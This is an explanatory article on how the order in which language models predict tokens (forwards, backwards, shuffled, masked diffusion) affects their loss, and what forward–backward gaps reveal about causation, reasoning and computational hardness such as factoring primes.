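# What generation order reveals about how language models represent causes and reasons

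## What does it mean to say a language model works in an order?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns these probabilities from large collections of writing and can produce new text by choosing likely words one after another. Nearly all models in everyday use generate text from left to right, but the mathematics does not require this. Researchers have trained the same kinds of network to predict text from the last word to the first, in a scrambled order, or in no fixed order.

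People compare models that work in different orders for two reasons. First, text describes events that happen in time and cause one another, so a model that does better in one direction may have learned something about time or causation, though some patterns may just be easier to learn from one end. Second, many models write out reasons along with an answer, and the order of the two might help show whether the reasons produced the answer.

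### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually get their own token, while rare words are split into several. An example vocabulary in Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, keeps "undoubtedly" whole but builds "bestest" and "beeaaaach" from smaller pieces.

An autoregressive model produces tokens one at a time and predicts each from those it already has. The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. In *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an illustrative model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

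During training, the penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. The penalty is 0.82 nats if that token is "all" and 2.53 nats if it is "that". (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.) The loss is the average penalty per token, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong.

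Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.2 nats is a perplexity of about 9, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Both figures depend on how many tokens a text is split into, so they can be compared fairly only between models that split the text the same way.

### Why a perfect model has no preferred direction

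Take a text of three tokens. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into one-token predictions, here from left to right:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The upright bar means "given". The rule works equally well from the other end:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₃) × P(x₂ | x₃) × P(x₁ | x₂, x₃)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(x₂ | x₁) is P(x₁, x₂) divided by P(x₁), and P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is P(x₁, x₂, x₃) divided by P(x₁, x₂). Multiplying P(x₁) by both fractions cancels everything except P(x₁, x₂, x₃), the probability of all three tokens together. The backward product simplifies to the same probability. Each way of splitting the joint probability like this is called a factorisation order. Three tokens have six factorisation orders, and ten tokens have 3,628,800.

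Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the penalties on the tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, which does not depend on direction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove the general case in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*: for a true probability distribution, perplexity is the same forwards, backwards and in any other order. In practice, every token's penalty must be included for this to hold. Researchers ensure this by placing a special marker before the text, so that the model can predict the first token from it. Without the marker, the forward total lacks the penalty on x₁ and the backward total lacks the penalty on the last token, so the two are not comparable.

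Real models only estimate the probabilities. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) splits the expected total loss into the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Entropy is the same in both directions, so a backward model with a higher loss than its forward counterpart has learned the distribution less well. Trained models do show a small gap of this kind.

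Researchers train a separate model for each order because computing backward predictions from a forward model is infeasible in practice. A forward model assigns a probability to every complete text, which in principle determines every backward prediction too. But using it to predict a token from the text that follows requires adding up the probabilities of every possible text that could come before. GPT-2, the older OpenAI model whose design Luo and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so ten unknown tokens already mean about 10⁴⁷ candidate texts.

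### The 81 sums

The totals match, but the penalties on individual tokens can look quite different. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the multiplication table. Their miniature language consists of the 81 expressions A × B = CD, where A and B run from 1 to 9 and CD is the two-digit product, with a zero in front when needed. All 81 are equally likely. For 3 × 4 = 12, a perfect model pays these penalties, in nats:

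| Digit | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| A = 3 | 2.20 | 0 |
| B = 4 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| C = 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| D = 2 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Total | 4.4 | 4.4 |

In the forward column, A could be any of nine digits, so it contributes ln 9, or 2.20 nats. B could also be any of nine digits and contributes the same amount. A and B determine the product, so C and D contribute nothing.

The backward model's losses come from counting. It predicts D first, before seeing any other digit. Twelve of the 81 products end in 2, so the loss for D = 2 is ln(81/12) = 1.91. Four of those twelve equal 12 (2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 6 × 2), and two each equal 02, 32, 42 and 72, so the loss for C = 1 is ln(12/4) = 1.10. One of the remaining four has B = 4, which gives a loss of ln 4 = 1.39. That leaves only 3 × 4, so A must be 3 and its loss is zero. The probabilities multiply to 1/81, as they must.

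The backward penalties are distributed differently for other multiplications. For 5 × 5 = 25, they are 2.20 on D, 2.20 on C and zero after that, because nine products end in 5 and only one of them is 25.

Papadopoulos and colleagues add that the equality depends on the logarithmic penalty. It fails for a cruder score such as the number of correct first guesses. Of the 324 digits in the 81 sums, a perfect forward predictor that always picks the most likely digit gets 180 right and a perfect backward predictor gets 158, even though neither has anything left to learn about the multiplication table. A difference in accuracy between directions is therefore weaker evidence about what a model has learned than a difference in loss.

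### Shannon's backward guesser

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person do the prediction task that language models now do. The subject guessed an English text letter by letter, with the space as a 27th symbol, and kept guessing each letter until he got it right. In one experiment, the subject worked backward, guessing the letter before those he already knew.

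Shannon described the reverse task as "subjectively much more difficult", yet the scores were only slightly worse. The subject guessed 70 of 101 letters correctly on the first try going forwards, and 66 of 101 going backwards on a different sample. The difference was larger for difficult letters, with four needing more than eight guesses in the forward sample and nine in the reverse one.

The experiment tested one person on two short passages, so a gap of four correct first guesses in 101 could easily be chance. Even a perfect predictor can get a different number of first guesses right in each direction. Shannon pointed out that the uncertainty is equal in both. The entropy of the next letter, given the letters before it, is the entropy of the longer block of letters minus the entropy of the shorter one, and reading the blocks backwards changes neither. The feeling of difficulty must therefore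 come from the reader, who has practised only one direction.

### Models that use other orders

A backward model has the same architecture and settings as its forward counterpart. Papadopoulos and colleagues change only the training text, reversing the order of tokens in each slice, so the model learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one.

A permuted-order model receives its tokens in a fixed shuffled order. Luo and colleagues applied the same shuffle to every stretch of text that filled the model's 1,024-token window. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) describes a variant with one shuffle for each sentence length, so that all ten-word sentences, for example, are shuffled the same way. A fixed shuffle destroys no information, and the equality of total losses also applies to it.

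Researchers can also vary the order of prediction without rearranging the text. In *XLNet*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained a network on randomly drawn factorisation orders and gave it each token's position in the original sentence. Over many examples, the network learns to predict a token from neighbours on either side.

Masked diffusion models start from blanked-out text and fill in the blanks over several steps. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the network is trained to recover a random subset of missing tokens from the context on both sides. According to *dUltra* (2025), this training loss is equivalent, under mild conditions, to the average loss over all possible orders. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) proves that the order makes no difference if the model's predictions are exactly right for every pattern of blanks. Real models' predictions are not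 exactly right, so filling in the same text in two different orders can give two different probabilities for it.

### What "causal" means in a causal mask

The term "causal mask" is easy to misunderstand, because "causal" here refers to the order of positions in a text. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. To train a left-to-right model on a whole passage at once, engineers use a causal mask to block each position from getting information from later ones, which contain the words the model is learning to predict. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the network computes a score for each pair of positions and the mask adds minus infinity to the score if the information would come from a later position. The network then converts the scores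 into weights, and the masked pairs get a weight of zero.

The word "causal" here refers only to the order in which a model processes text. In a footnote, *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains the term as the assumption that "future" inputs should not affect "past" ones, and puts both words in quotation marks. Jurafsky and Martin use "causal" and "autoregressive" as synonyms for left-to-right generation. A backward model is also "causal" in the engineers' sense because it has the same causal mask as a forward one. Since it reads text in reverse, the mask hides the beginning of the sentence from it. The mask contains no information about which events in the world cause which others.

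### Six orders that are easy to confuse

Consider the sentence "The street was wet because it had rained." At least six kinds of order apply to it.

| Order | What it arranges | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training order | Tokens, as the model learns to predict them | "The" comes first for a forward model, "rained" for a backward one |
| Decoding order | Tokens, as the finished model writes them | A masked diffusion model might write "rained" first and "street" last |
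| Mention order | Events, as the text names them | Wet street, then rain |
| Event order | Events, as they happened | Rain, then wet street |
| Causal order | Causes and their effects | The rain made the street wet |
| Premise to conclusion | What someone takes as given and what they infer from it | The sentence leaves this open |

Training order and decoding order are the same in an ordinary autoregressive model, but they can differ in a masked diffusion model. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that one trained model can produce different distributions of text under different decoding procedures. A perfect model that filled in one token at a time would produce the same distribution in every order.

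In the example, mention order is the reverse of event order. A forward model processes "wet" before it predicts "rained", so it reaches the effect before the cause, while a backward model reaches the cause first. If the sentence were "It had rained, so the street was wet", this would be reversed. Whether left-to-right order matches the order of events therefore depends on how the writer phrased the sentence.

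The two wordings report the same events, but they are different texts, and the chain rule gives no reason to expect them to be equally probable. It equates only different ways of predicting the same text. *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026) makes this distinction for whole passages. Rearranging the sentences produces a new text, while changing the order in which a model fills in the tokens does not. We can learn something about how writers arrange their material from an experiment that moves sentences around, but such an experiment does not test whether forward and backward loss are equal.

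Event order also differs from causal order. A church bell may ring before the rain without causing it, and a model could learn that the bell usually comes first without representing that the rain would fall even if nobody rang the bell.

The order from premise to conclusion is also distinct from the order from cause to effect. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it must have rained reasons from effect to cause, while someone who hears the rain and expects a wet street reasons from cause to effect. The word "because" can blur this difference, since it can introduce either a cause or a piece of evidence. In "It must have rained, because the street is wet", the wet street is the speaker's reason for believing that it rained, not the cause of the rain. Similarly, the reasons a language model writes down may be good premises for its answer, in the proper order, even if the computation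 that produced the answer did not use them.

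## Do models predict text worse backwards than forwards?

Models usually predict text slightly worse backwards than forwards. In the most careful comparisons on ordinary prose, a backward model's loss is roughly 0.5% to 3% higher than that of a matched forward model. Some researchers have found no gap, and others have questioned whether the early experiments compared the two directions fairly.

### Matched models on web text

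Papadopoulos and colleagues were the first to measure the difference carefully. Earlier papers had compared the two directions only in passing, and a few had reported slightly better results for backward models.

The text came from CC-100, a collection of web pages in many languages. For each language, the researchers trained a forward and a backward model from scratch on the same slices of text in the same sequence. Both models received a start marker. The researchers measured the losses on about 250,000 slices kept out of training.

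The main models had 405 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and a context length of 256 tokens, the most they could use at once. After about 27 billion tokens of training, the English forward model had a loss of 2.880 nats and the backward model 2.902, a gap of 0.76%. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 2.65%. The backward loss became higher than the forward loss early in training, and the two curves then ran almost parallel.

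Smaller models had smaller gaps. A plus sign means that the backward model did worse:

| Parameters | English gap | French gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | +0.10% | +0.63% |
| 22.0 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

Chance could explain some of the smallest differences, because models that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses. To measure this variation, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the 405-million-parameter Greek models four times. The forward loss was 2.802 ± 0.005 and the backward loss 2.871 ± 0.003, so the Greek gap was far larger than the variation between runs. But the English gaps at 13.7 and 22 million parameters are only about 0.004 nats, which is similar to the variation between the Greek runs.

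The smallest English model does better backwards by about 0.015 nats, which is harder to dismiss. The smallest English versions of two older designs, the GRU and the LSTM, also did slightly better backwards, by 0.07% and 0.27%. These networks read one token at a time and keep a running summary instead of using attention. Their larger versions showed the usual pattern of doing worse backwards, by 0.34% and 0.15% in English and by more than 0.6% in French, so this pattern is not limited to transformers.

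The gap also grew with context length, as the researchers had expected, when they varied it from 16 to 512 tokens. With a context of two tokens, a model only has to learn how often each pair of tokens occurs, which is equally easy in either direction, so any asymmetry must come from longer stretches of text.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that models predicted text worse backwards than forwards in all eleven languages they tested. With shorter training runs, the gaps at 405 million parameters ranged from 0.61% in English to 2.4% in Greek and French. Arabic (1.91%) and Hebrew (2.37%) are written from right to left, but this doesn't affect the comparison because models receive the tokens in reading order. Tagalog, which usually puts the verb first, had a gap of 1.48%.

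### Larger models

The gap might have been a weakness of small models that would disappear with more parameters and data. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained much larger pairs of forward and backward models on 350 billion tokens of English web text. They used each text only once, so the training loss should be close to the loss on new text.

| Training text | Parameters | Forward loss | Backward loss | Gap in nats | Gap in % |
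|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 2 billion | 2.668 | 2.724 | 0.056 | 2.10 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2 billion | 2.345 | 2.396 | 0.051 | 2.17 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 8 billion | 2.087 | 2.138 | 0.051 | 2.44 |

The gap clearly persists at this scale, but these figures do not show that it keeps growing. On FineWeb-Edu, it is 0.051 nats at both sizes. The percentage is the gap divided by the forward loss, and it rises only because the larger model has a lower forward loss.

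The largest models that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained had 1.6 billion parameters. Between their 405-million-parameter models and these, the German gap rose from 1.46% to 1.59% but stayed at about 0.046 nats. The Vietnamese gap grew on both measures, from 1.67% to 2.81% and from about 0.040 to 0.059 nats.

Zhang and colleagues describe their gap as similar to the earlier one. It is similar to the French result, but the Apple models were trained on English, for which Papadopoulos and colleagues found a gap of only 0.76%. It is unclear why the English gap was about three times as large in the Apple models, because the two projects differed in model size, data and length of training.

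In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also trained matched forward and backward models, at sizes of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They used 435 billion tokens, about a third of which were mathematics or code. In their loss curves, the backward model again learns more slowly and finishes with a higher loss.

### Did the early experiments compare the same text?

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including one of their own, did not test the equality that the chain rule predicts. They list three faults, any of which could have led the forward and backward models to score different sequences.

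One source of error is a missing start marker, which leaves a different token unscored in each direction. This matters more in shorter texts. If the penalties on those two tokens differ by 5 nats, the comparison shifts by only about 0.005 nats per token over a slice of 1,024 tokens, but by 0.5 over a ten-token sentence, which is far more than the gap under study. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem by using a marker in both directions, and Luo and colleagues cite them for the practice.

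The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together. It normally learns from forward text, which might also give forward models an advantage. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this by reversing the Greek and French text letter by letter, training a new tokenizer on the result, and then training a forward and a backward model with the new tokens. The forward model still did better, by almost the same margin.

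Luo and colleagues object that a retrained tokenizer splits the text differently, so the two directions no longer involve the same tokens. This would be a serious problem if the forward and backward models had used different tokenizers, but both used the retrained one in this experiment and the ordinary one in the main experiments. The published gaps do not depend on the retrained tokenizer, which was only a control.

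The remaining objection is that Papadopoulos and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, confused reversing a problem with reversing a string of tokens. Multiplying two numbers and factoring their product are different tasks and may not be equally hard. The objection concerns arithmetic experiments that the researchers used to explain the gap, so even if it were correct, it would not affect the measurements on web text.

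It also does not fit the experiments as the papers describe them. Papadopoulos and colleagues used strings such as "0019 × 0023 ↔ 73400000", in which the digits of the product appear in reverse. The forward and backward models trained on the same strings, and a perfect model's loss would be about 17.64 nats per string in either direction. Zhang and colleagues wrote their equations in two ways, with the product last or first, but they trained a forward and a backward model on each version, so each pair is a proper comparison.

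The criticism therefore applies more strongly to other studies, including *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), an earlier paper by Luo, Ramscar and Love. They trained GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers and found higher perplexity backwards than forwards at all three sizes, but they used no start marker and retrained the tokenizer for the reversed text. Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with both faults corrected.

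### Forward, backward and scrambled GPT-2 models

For the new experiment, Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience publications. The models covered every combination of three sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters), three token orders (forward, backward and a fixed scramble) and three sets of random starting values. Every model used the same tokenizer and the same 1,024-token slices, each with a start marker.

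The forward models still had lower perplexity on average at every size, but largely the same passages were difficult in both directions. Across 9,413 passages that the models had not trained on, the correlation between forward and backward perplexity was 0.995, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

Luo and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, here the average difference between forward and backward perplexity divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It was 0.19 for the smallest models, 0.42 for the middle size and 0.67 for the largest. Cohen's d measures how consistent the gap is from passage to passage, not how large it is in nats. If the differences follow a bell curve, the forward model does better on about 58% of passages when d is 0.19 and about 75% when d is 0.67.

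The result for the smallest models is weak because two forward models of that size with different random starting values differed by a d of about 0.31, more than the average difference between directions. At 774 million parameters, models with the same token order differed by only 0.10 to 0.14, well below the gap of 0.67 between directions.

The permuted-order models, trained on scrambled tokens, had much higher perplexity than the forward or backward models at every size, with d between 2.0 and 2.4. Passage difficulty also correlated less closely between the permuted-order and forward models than between the backward and forward models, though the permuted-order correlation rose from 0.889 to 0.957 as the models grew. A perfect model would have the same perplexity in any order, so the higher perplexity reflects how hard the scrambled text was to learn.

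To find out what the networks were doing differently, Luo and colleagues first measured how evenly each one spread its attention weights, on a scale from 0 (all the weight on one token) to 1 (equal weight on every token). The forward and backward models had similar values. The permuted-order models spread their attention much more evenly, especially in the early and middle layers.

Forward and backward models both gave more attention to neighbouring tokens and those at the far end of the context than to those in between. In the permuted-order models, attention generally fell with distance and did not rise again at the far end. Forward and backward models' internal representations of the same text were also more similar to each other than to those of a permuted-order model, although all the similarities weakened in deeper layers.

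Luo and colleagues attribute the differences in perplexity to these attention patterns. Their evidence applies mainly to the scrambled order, since the forward and backward models attend to text in much the same way. It is also correlational, because they did not change a model's attention to see whether its loss would change. The causation could run the other way, with a model spreading its attention widely because it cannot find useful clues nearby.

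### Studies that found little or no gap

By contrast, *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found almost identical loss curves for forward and backward training. The models used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design and were trained from scratch on English, German, Korean and Arabic web text. A 1.1-billion-parameter model gave the same result in English.

Two curves can look identical even with a gap of this size between them. Training loss usually falls by several nats, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.05 is hard to see on a graph with that range, and Papadopoulos and colleagues had to enlarge part of their own graph to make it visible. The training may also have been too short. The example run from Yu and colleagues used about 2,400 steps and a billion tokens, compared with 27 billion tokens for Papadopoulos and colleagues and 350 billion at Apple. The paper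 by Yu and colleagues is also unclear about whether separate models learned the two directions or one model learned both.

When Yu and colleagues compared forward and backward losses text by text, the differences centred on zero, and over half of the texts were easier to predict in reverse. Compared with forward prediction, backward prediction did better on books and scientific papers than on Wikipedia and general web pages. The texts with the largest advantage for forward prediction were often repetitive, such as software manuals and advertisements. An average gap can therefore hide large differences between kinds of text, and its size may depend on what a collection contains.

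*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) also treats the two directions as about equally hard. It describes reversed text as another language for the model to learn, with "a similar difficulty in terms of perplexity".

Research on "impossible languages", artificial versions of English that break the patterns of human language, also gives mixed results. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones. GPT-2 learned a language that reverses the tokens within each sentence nearly as well as the unreversed control, and much better than languages with shuffled tokens.

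Reversing each sentence separately is a milder change than reversing a whole text, because the sentences stay in their original order. If the forward advantage depends on long stretches of text, as the results on context length suggest, reversing single sentences should have little effect. Luo and colleagues also criticise Kallini and colleagues, among others, for leaving out the start marker, an omission that matters more for short texts. An English sentence usually begins with a word that is harder to predict than the full stop at its end. Leaving the first token of each version unscored would therefore tend to make the reversed sentences look harder to predict than they are.

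Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Scaling Makes It Possible* and found that reversing each sentence raised GPT-2's perplexity from 21.00 to 21.24, or 1.1%. That increase is about 0.011 nats, half the English gap that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured with whole slices. Reversing only the part of a sentence after a randomly placed marker raised perplexity more, by 9.9%. Shuffling each sentence in a fixed way that depended on its length raised it by 58%.

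Jia and colleagues found that two larger Llama 3.2 models predicted reversed sentences very slightly better than forward ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, reversal lowered perplexity from 4.20 to 4.18. But in the paper's comparison of training methods, reversal raised perplexity from 5.00 to 5.07, so the advantage does not look reliable. These models had also learned from trillions of tokens of forward text before the experiment, so the result shows how well they adapt to reversed sentences rather than how well a new model learns them.

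Which direction is easier to learn can also vary by language. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) applied the same reversal to English, Russian, Italian and Hebrew, and reversed Italian was easier to learn than real Italian. In contrast, Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed longer slices and found a forward advantage in every language they tested.

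### Code and artificial data

Papadopoulos and colleagues left the question open for computer code. Yu and colleagues' text-by-text comparison offers a hint, since material from the code-hosting site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tended to be easier to predict forwards. Yin and colleagues included code in their training data, but their loss curves combine it with prose and mathematics.

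The gap can be much larger in artificial data. On the strings of prime numbers, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured a total loss of 22.2 nats per string for the forward model and 30.2 for the backward one. On ordinary multiplication with the product last, Zhang and colleagues found losses of 0.86 forwards and 0.94 backwards, and the two figures swapped when they put the product first. Which direction is easier therefore depends on how the data are arranged.

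Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, used pairs of random strings instead of language or arithmetic. Each input had exactly one output, but several inputs could share the same output. Even a perfect predictor can't be certain which input produced a shared output, so he subtracted the loss this makes unavoidable before comparing the directions. GPT-2 models still did worse at predicting inputs from outputs, by 1.16 nats in one setting. The experiment compares two separate tasks rather than one text read in both directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the gaps for prose.

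### How small the gap is in practice

For the 405-million-parameter English models, a gap of 0.022 nats means a perplexity of 18.2 backwards and 17.8 forwards. On average, the backward model assigns the correct token about 98% of the probability that the forward model does. This figure is about 93% for the French models and 95% for Apple's 8-billion-parameter pair.

Loss also measures how far a model could compress a text. At these rates, the English forward model could compress 1,000 tokens to about 519 bytes, and the backward model could compress them to about 523.

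Model size affects loss much more than direction does. Apple's 8-billion-parameter backward model has a loss of 2.138, compared with 2.345 for the 2-billion-parameter forward model. If loss falls smoothly between those two sizes, this backward model predicts text about as well as a 6-billion-parameter forward model would. By the same estimate, the 405-million-parameter English backward model matches a forward model with about 370 million parameters.

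## Why would one direction be harder to learn than the other?

A perfect model would do equally well in both directions, so the gap must come from something that keeps a limited backward model further from the minimum loss than a forward one. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish two possible obstacles. The network may be unable to represent the backward probabilities because no setting of its parameters computes them, or such settings may exist but training does not find them with the available data and time.

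Loss curves on ordinary text cannot show which of these obstacles is responsible, and Papadopoulos and colleagues leave the question open. Results on artificial data are easier to interpret because researchers can calculate the minimum loss and see exactly where a model fails to reach it.

### Is the left context more informative?

Yin and colleagues, who trained the backward model LEDOM, give an explanation that can be ruled out without an experiment. They say that the text before a token is on average more informative about it than the text after it, and they attribute this to causality, syntax and the way discourse unfolds. In their notation, H(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) is lower on average than H(xₜ | x₍>ₜ₎), where H is entropy.

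This can't be the case, because by the chain rule the uncertainties about individual tokens add up to the same total in both directions, and so have the same average. In the 81 multiplication sums, for example, the average is 1.10 nats per digit either way. Yin and colleagues themselves say, just before giving their explanation, that both directions have the same theoretical optimum.

A weaker version of the claim could be true, that the left context contains no more information on average but is easier for a network of limited size to use. But this only restates the gap without explaining what makes one side easier to use.

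### Multiplying and factoring primes

One possible reason is that one direction requires a harder computation. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product seems to be much harder, although the product contains the same information. Papadopoulos and colleagues used this contrast to generate 100 million strings, each containing a prime p, a larger prime q and their product with its digits reversed. Both primes are below 100,000. They trained a forward and a backward model of the 405-million-parameter design on these strings.

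The minimum loss follows from the number of possible prime pairs. There are 9,592 primes below 100,000, so choosing one at random has an entropy of ln 9,592, or 9.169 nats, and choosing two has 18.337 nats. The smaller prime always comes first, so each pair appears in only one order. This removes ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and leaves 17.64 nats.

For a perfect forward model, all of this uncertainty is in p and q, and the product then follows. For a perfect backward model it is all in the product, and q and p follow from that. The trained models had these losses, in nats:

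| Part of the string | Perfect forward | Trained forward | Perfect backward | Trained backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime p | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime q | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | 17.64 | 22.20 | 17.64 | 29.99 |

The paper's text gives the trained backward model's total as 30.2 nats, but the entries in its table add up to 29.99. The difference is too small to matter here.

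The forward model reached the minimum loss on both primes. Its entire excess loss, about 4.55 nats, was on the product, so it had learned to multiply only imperfectly. The backward model's excess loss was 12.35 nats.

Most of that excess (8.41 nats) comes from q. Without the product, the uncertainty in q would be 8.98 nats, so the product reduced it by only 0.57 nats, less than one bit. Even this small improvement may involve no factoring, because large products tend to have a large prime factor. A rough calculation that treats primes as evenly spread gives a reduction of about 0.58 nats from the product's size alone.

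Another 3.92 nats of the excess come from the product. To avoid this loss, the backward model would have to recognise which numbers are products of two primes. A similar rough calculation gives a loss of about 21.6 nats for a predictor that uses only how large these products tend to be and the fact that they nearly always end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which is close to the trained model's loss of 21.56. The model had learned to divide, however, since it predicted p almost perfectly when given both the product and q.

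Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the difficulty of factoring. They expect larger models to learn multiplication eventually, but they expect extracting q from the product to remain very hard. For primes this small, though, the difficulty is specific to the network. A short program can factor any of these products by trying each of the 9,592 primes. Only about 46 million different pairs exist, so the 100 million strings must contain many repeats, and a large enough network could memorise most of the answers.

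Factoring becomes a serious obstacle for every known method on ordinary computers only when the numbers are far larger than the products in the experiment, which have at most ten digits. The encryption system RSA depends on this difficulty, although nobody has proved that factoring is hard. *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (Recht, 2026) calls it one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers recently found cheaper attacks on RSA keys of 1,024 bits (about 309 digits), but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

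### One-way functions

Theorists make a general version of this argument using one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist but have not proved it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) shows that a one-way function would force a gap between the two orders for any predictor with limited computing time. Suppose X is a string of n random bits and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that gives each input a different output. If the predictor starts with X, it has n bits of unavoidable uncertainty about X and can then compute Y. If it starts with Y, it has n bits of uncertainty about Y and then cannot work out X efficiently, so its total uncertainty is higher. This difference grows faster than the logarithm of n. With unlimited time, the predictor could try every possible X until one gave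 the right Y, and the two totals would be equal.

A similar result concerns the lengths of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Describing x and then y given x takes about as much code as describing y and then x given y. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, explain that the classical proof of this symmetry relies on exhaustive search and does not carry over to programs with a time limit. Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that the symmetry fails for time-limited programs if one-way functions exist, as *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts. Goldberg and colleagues add that proving the failure for polynomial-time programs without any such assumption would settle long-standing open problems.

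Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea on transformers. They used rule 30, which updates a row of zeros and ones by replacing each cell according to its old value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe the rule is hard to run backwards, though nobody has proved it. The team applied the rule eight times to random rows and trained models to predict the starting and final rows in either order. The models reached the minimum loss when the starting row came first, but at the row lengths tested they stayed above it when the final row came first. The team also wrote out an explicit procedure by which a transformer can compute the forward direction.

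Their second experiment used records of real chess games, with the moves before the final board position in one format and after it in the other. Working out the position from the moves only requires following the rules, but working out the moves from the position requires inferring how the game went. Models had a higher loss when the position came first. The gap vanished when the researchers used little computing power, probably because such models learn only surface patterns that are equally easy in both orders. Similarly, the smallest models had little or no forward advantage on text.

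Finzi and colleagues estimate that the harder chess format also led models to learn more structure from the data. They suggest that models had to represent the board in more detail to predict the moves. A model with a higher loss may therefore still have learned more from its data.

A gap between the two directions can therefore arise from computation alone, even when both carry the same information. This doesn't show that ordinary prose contains much that is computationally hard to invert.

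### Sparse maps and their inverses

One direction can be harder to learn even when inversion is easy for a computer. Papadopoulos and colleagues show this with strings of the form x ↔ y, where x and y are equally long rows of zeros and ones. Each digit of y is the sum of certain digits of x, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. A matrix, or table, of zeros and ones shows which digits go into each sum. The matrix is sparse if it contains few ones.

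Here is an example with four digits. Each row of a matrix lists the digits that enter one sum:

| Forward map | Matrix row | Inverse map | Matrix row |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ = x₁ | 1 0 0 0 | x₁ = y₁ | 1 0 0 0 |
| y₂ = x₁ + x₂ | 1 1 0 0 | x₂ = y₁ + y₂ | 1 1 0 0 |
| y₃ = x₂ + x₃ | 0 1 1 0 | x₃ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ | 1 1 1 0 |
| y₄ = x₃ + x₄ | 0 0 1 1 | x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ | 1 1 1 1 |

The forward matrix has seven ones and the inverse has ten. The difference grows quickly with length, and with 20 digits the same pattern gives 39 ones forwards and 210 backwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues generated random sparse matrices with 30 rows and found that the inverses were usually much denser. As they added ones to the original matrix, the number of ones in the inverse levelled off at about 450 out of 900 entries, as in a completely random matrix.

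Long sums are hard for a network to discover because finding only some of the digits doesn't improve its predictions. With three of the four digits in the sum for x₄, it still predicts x₄ no better than a coin toss. For a 162-million-parameter model trained on 25-digit maps, denser matrices generally led to a higher final loss. On the sparser maps, loss fell in sudden steps as the model found more entries, and some runs got stuck with one entry missing. A large enough model could in principle learn any of these maps with enough training, so the obstacle is learning rather than representation.

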